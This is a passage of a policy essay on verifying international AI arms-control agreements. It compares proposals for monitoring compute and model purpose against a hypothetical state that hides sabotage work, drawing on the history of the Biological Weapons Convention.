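Suppose a state signs an agreement with its rival that requires the state to declare every training run above a certain size and bans it from developing models for sabotaging hospitals and power grids. The first rule is much like the example Daley uses to test his own argument. The second restricts purpose, as Article I of the BWC does.

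The state then sets up a civilian AI agency, which sells good translation, medical and programming tools. The agency trains one large general model in declared data centers and reports it honestly. Most of the staff know only about the products. A smaller group believes it is doing secret work on defending computer networks, which the agreement allows. In a defense ministry building that inspectors may not enter, a few dozen people adapt a copy of the model for sabotage. The data centers also have sealed orders to switch to military work if war breaks out.

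Three of the most detailed recent proposals would each catch some of this:

| Proposal | Rule on how much computing is done | Rule on what a model is for |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues: six ways to check large-scale computing | Would catch a large secret job in a declared center, and probably a large secret center. Would miss work on a few chips. | Would catch forbidden training data or mass sabotage on monitored chips. Would miss the adapted copy in the ministry. |
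| Scher and Thiergart: locate chips, rule out large training runs, confirm which model the inspectors are testing | Would catch missing chips and a large undeclared run in one place. Might miss a run spread over many small centers. | Would show that the tested model is the one in use at a monitored center. Would not show what other copies do. |
| Scher: 28 ways to check a ban on some AI research | Would make it hard to use secretly developed methods in monitored centers. Would miss small experiments on hidden chips. | Could catch hostile training in reviewed code, or a project that an insider reports. Could miss a small, loyal team. |

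The proposal from Baker and colleagues offers the most protection against a large secret run because it uses six largely independent methods. Three rely on people, and the others are security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Only the methods that rely on people are close to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical ones until there is a lot more progress.

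Their scheme covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and the sabotage team needs far less. Their list of possible rules includes limits on military models, which inspectors might check by looking for weapons data in training, but they concede that small models may often be enough for narrow military uses. They also leave others to work out how to turn a political aim into a test that a machine can run. A machine can check a limit on training compute, but not a ban on sabotage, because the skills involved are dual-use.

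Scher and Thiergart think that physical access could often substitute for technology that does not exist yet, with inspectors visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. Such inspections would work well at the civilian agency, which declares its model honestly, so inspectors would find nothing wrong there.

Scher's later proposal comes closest to a purpose rule, because it concerns the content of research. Besides the automated screening of code, it would have inspectors review large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A state might develop a new method in secret, but it would struggle to use it unnoticed in the big monitored centers. Inspectors would also test models for unexplained improvements. These might alert outsiders as the deaths in Sverdlovsk did, but only if the state let them test the model.

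Scher calls secret data centers the most difficult challenge. He estimates that a legal ban would cut worldwide effort on forbidden AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he admits this estimate is speculative. The threat of prison might well deter companies and academics, but it would not deter a project that the government runs itself, as the Soviet government ran Biopreparat.

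None of the three proposals would reliably find the sabotage team, but all of them could make a much larger violation hard to hide. This fits with *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, which found that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Whether such agreements are worth having depends on how much of the danger comes from large projects.

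### Whether agreement is possible

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis (2026) considers agreements to stop people using AI to make biological weapons "disconnected from reality", and his reasons apply more widely. He thinks calls for a treaty skip the hard part, because rivals must first see the same danger and agree that it needs joint action. American and Soviet leaders saw the same danger after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when they still remembered a world war. Lewis sees neither condition today. China worries about AI as a weapon but seems to believe it can manage the risk without slowing down. It might also join talks to hold back the United States, since in past negotiations on conventional weapons it proposed limits that covered American arms and left out its own.

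He would keep the talks small, because every additional participant makes agreement harder. The difficulty the BWC's members have had in reaching unanimity supports his view. He also warns against acting on ambiguous evidence without inspections. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan because satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making banned weapons.

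The Soviet case is probably the best evidence for Lewis's view. Moscow signed a treaty it did not intend to keep, and no inspection rules would have made it stop wanting the weapons. Some political signals on AI have also been discouraging. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. That July Washington and Beijing published AI policies that, according to NIPP, reached opposite conclusions.

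Attitudes among developers have changed since then. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from the major AI companies asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. But Lewis's first condition concerns governments, and a request from American companies does not show that China sees the same danger.

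Daley is less pessimistic about motives. He describes a modest bargain in which both countries keep developing AI but warn each other about the largest training runs, because neither wants a surprise. This could work if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. If a lead would be decisive, the leading country has no reason to reveal what it is doing.

He worries most that progress on one problem makes another worse. A country that fears spying restricts the data it hands over, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement at home use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the fear of spying. Better AI speeds up this cycle because it extracts more from the data and also helps cheaters. The BWC's history fits the argument well, since the draft protocol's protections for secrets strengthened the American case that visits would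 find nothing.

Daley suggests testing doubts about the proposed checks before negotiations begin. Experts trusted by both sides would try to defeat the checks and publish how often they succeeded, but not their methods. Politicians could then debate a measured risk, and would find it harder to object by citing every imaginable trick. Daley expects this only to slow the cycle.

### Whether to build the tools first

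Panda and McKeon think politics has mattered more than technology in nuclear verification, but they advise doing the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. They want nuclear and AI specialists to work together and propose an exchange for verification experts.

The strongest support for their advice comes from nuclear testing. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley, who describes this work, doubts that AI allows so much time and proposes short rounds of testing instead. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can now change global security faster than governments can design rules. For comparison, the negotiations on the BWC protocol lasted more than six years.

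On the Effective Altruism Forum, *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* takes the opposite view on the most ambitious tools. Its author thinks secure monitoring hardware and cryptographic proofs of training can wait until after a first, interim deal, because governments would not trust them on the first day and far more money and people would be available once a deal existed.

That is a fair argument about expensive hardware, though Scher and Thiergart warn that some of it needs years of development that money can't shorten much. The argument is weaker for simpler measures. Every month without chip tracking adds to the number of chips that inspectors would later have to find. Trials against disguised targets are also worth running early. The BWC's trial inspections apparently included no disguised targets, and in 2001 diplomats were still arguing about whether visits could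 expose a hidden weapons plant. AI researchers can run such trials now, with hidden training runs as well as hidden objectives.

The American think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures together. But in the October podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The two tasks overlap, since a government that does not know what its own companies are training can't accurately declare it to other countries.

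### A rule without inspections

Some people would settle at first for a ban without inspections, as governments did with the BWC in 1972. The treaty still gave Britain and the United States grounds for their protest in 1990, because without it the program Vladimir Pasechnik described would have been legal. It also gave President Yeltsin a standard to enforce when he outlawed the work in 1992, and Russia accepts that the weapons are forbidden even in its present denials.

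Transparency can strengthen an arms control rule without proving that everyone obeys it. In the NTI collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, James Revill and three colleagues argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for slowing biological arms races. It can still make governments more confident that others are keeping their commitments.

The Soviet Union built most of its biological weapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States lost little by keeping its own promise, because it had already given up weapons that it thought were of doubtful use. Few governments doubt the usefulness of advanced AI. A country that stopped training large models while its rival secretly continued might fall behind for good, so accepting a limit on computing without checks would be reckless.

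An unverified ban makes more sense when a country loses little by complying even if others don't. The hypothetical ban on models built to sabotage hospitals may meet that condition, because a government that complied would still have its commercial AI, its defenses and its other weapons. Inspectors would probably never find a team working on such a model in a ministry building. But if a team member defected, other governments could accuse the state of breaking its promise, as Britain and the United States accused the Soviet Union in May 1990.
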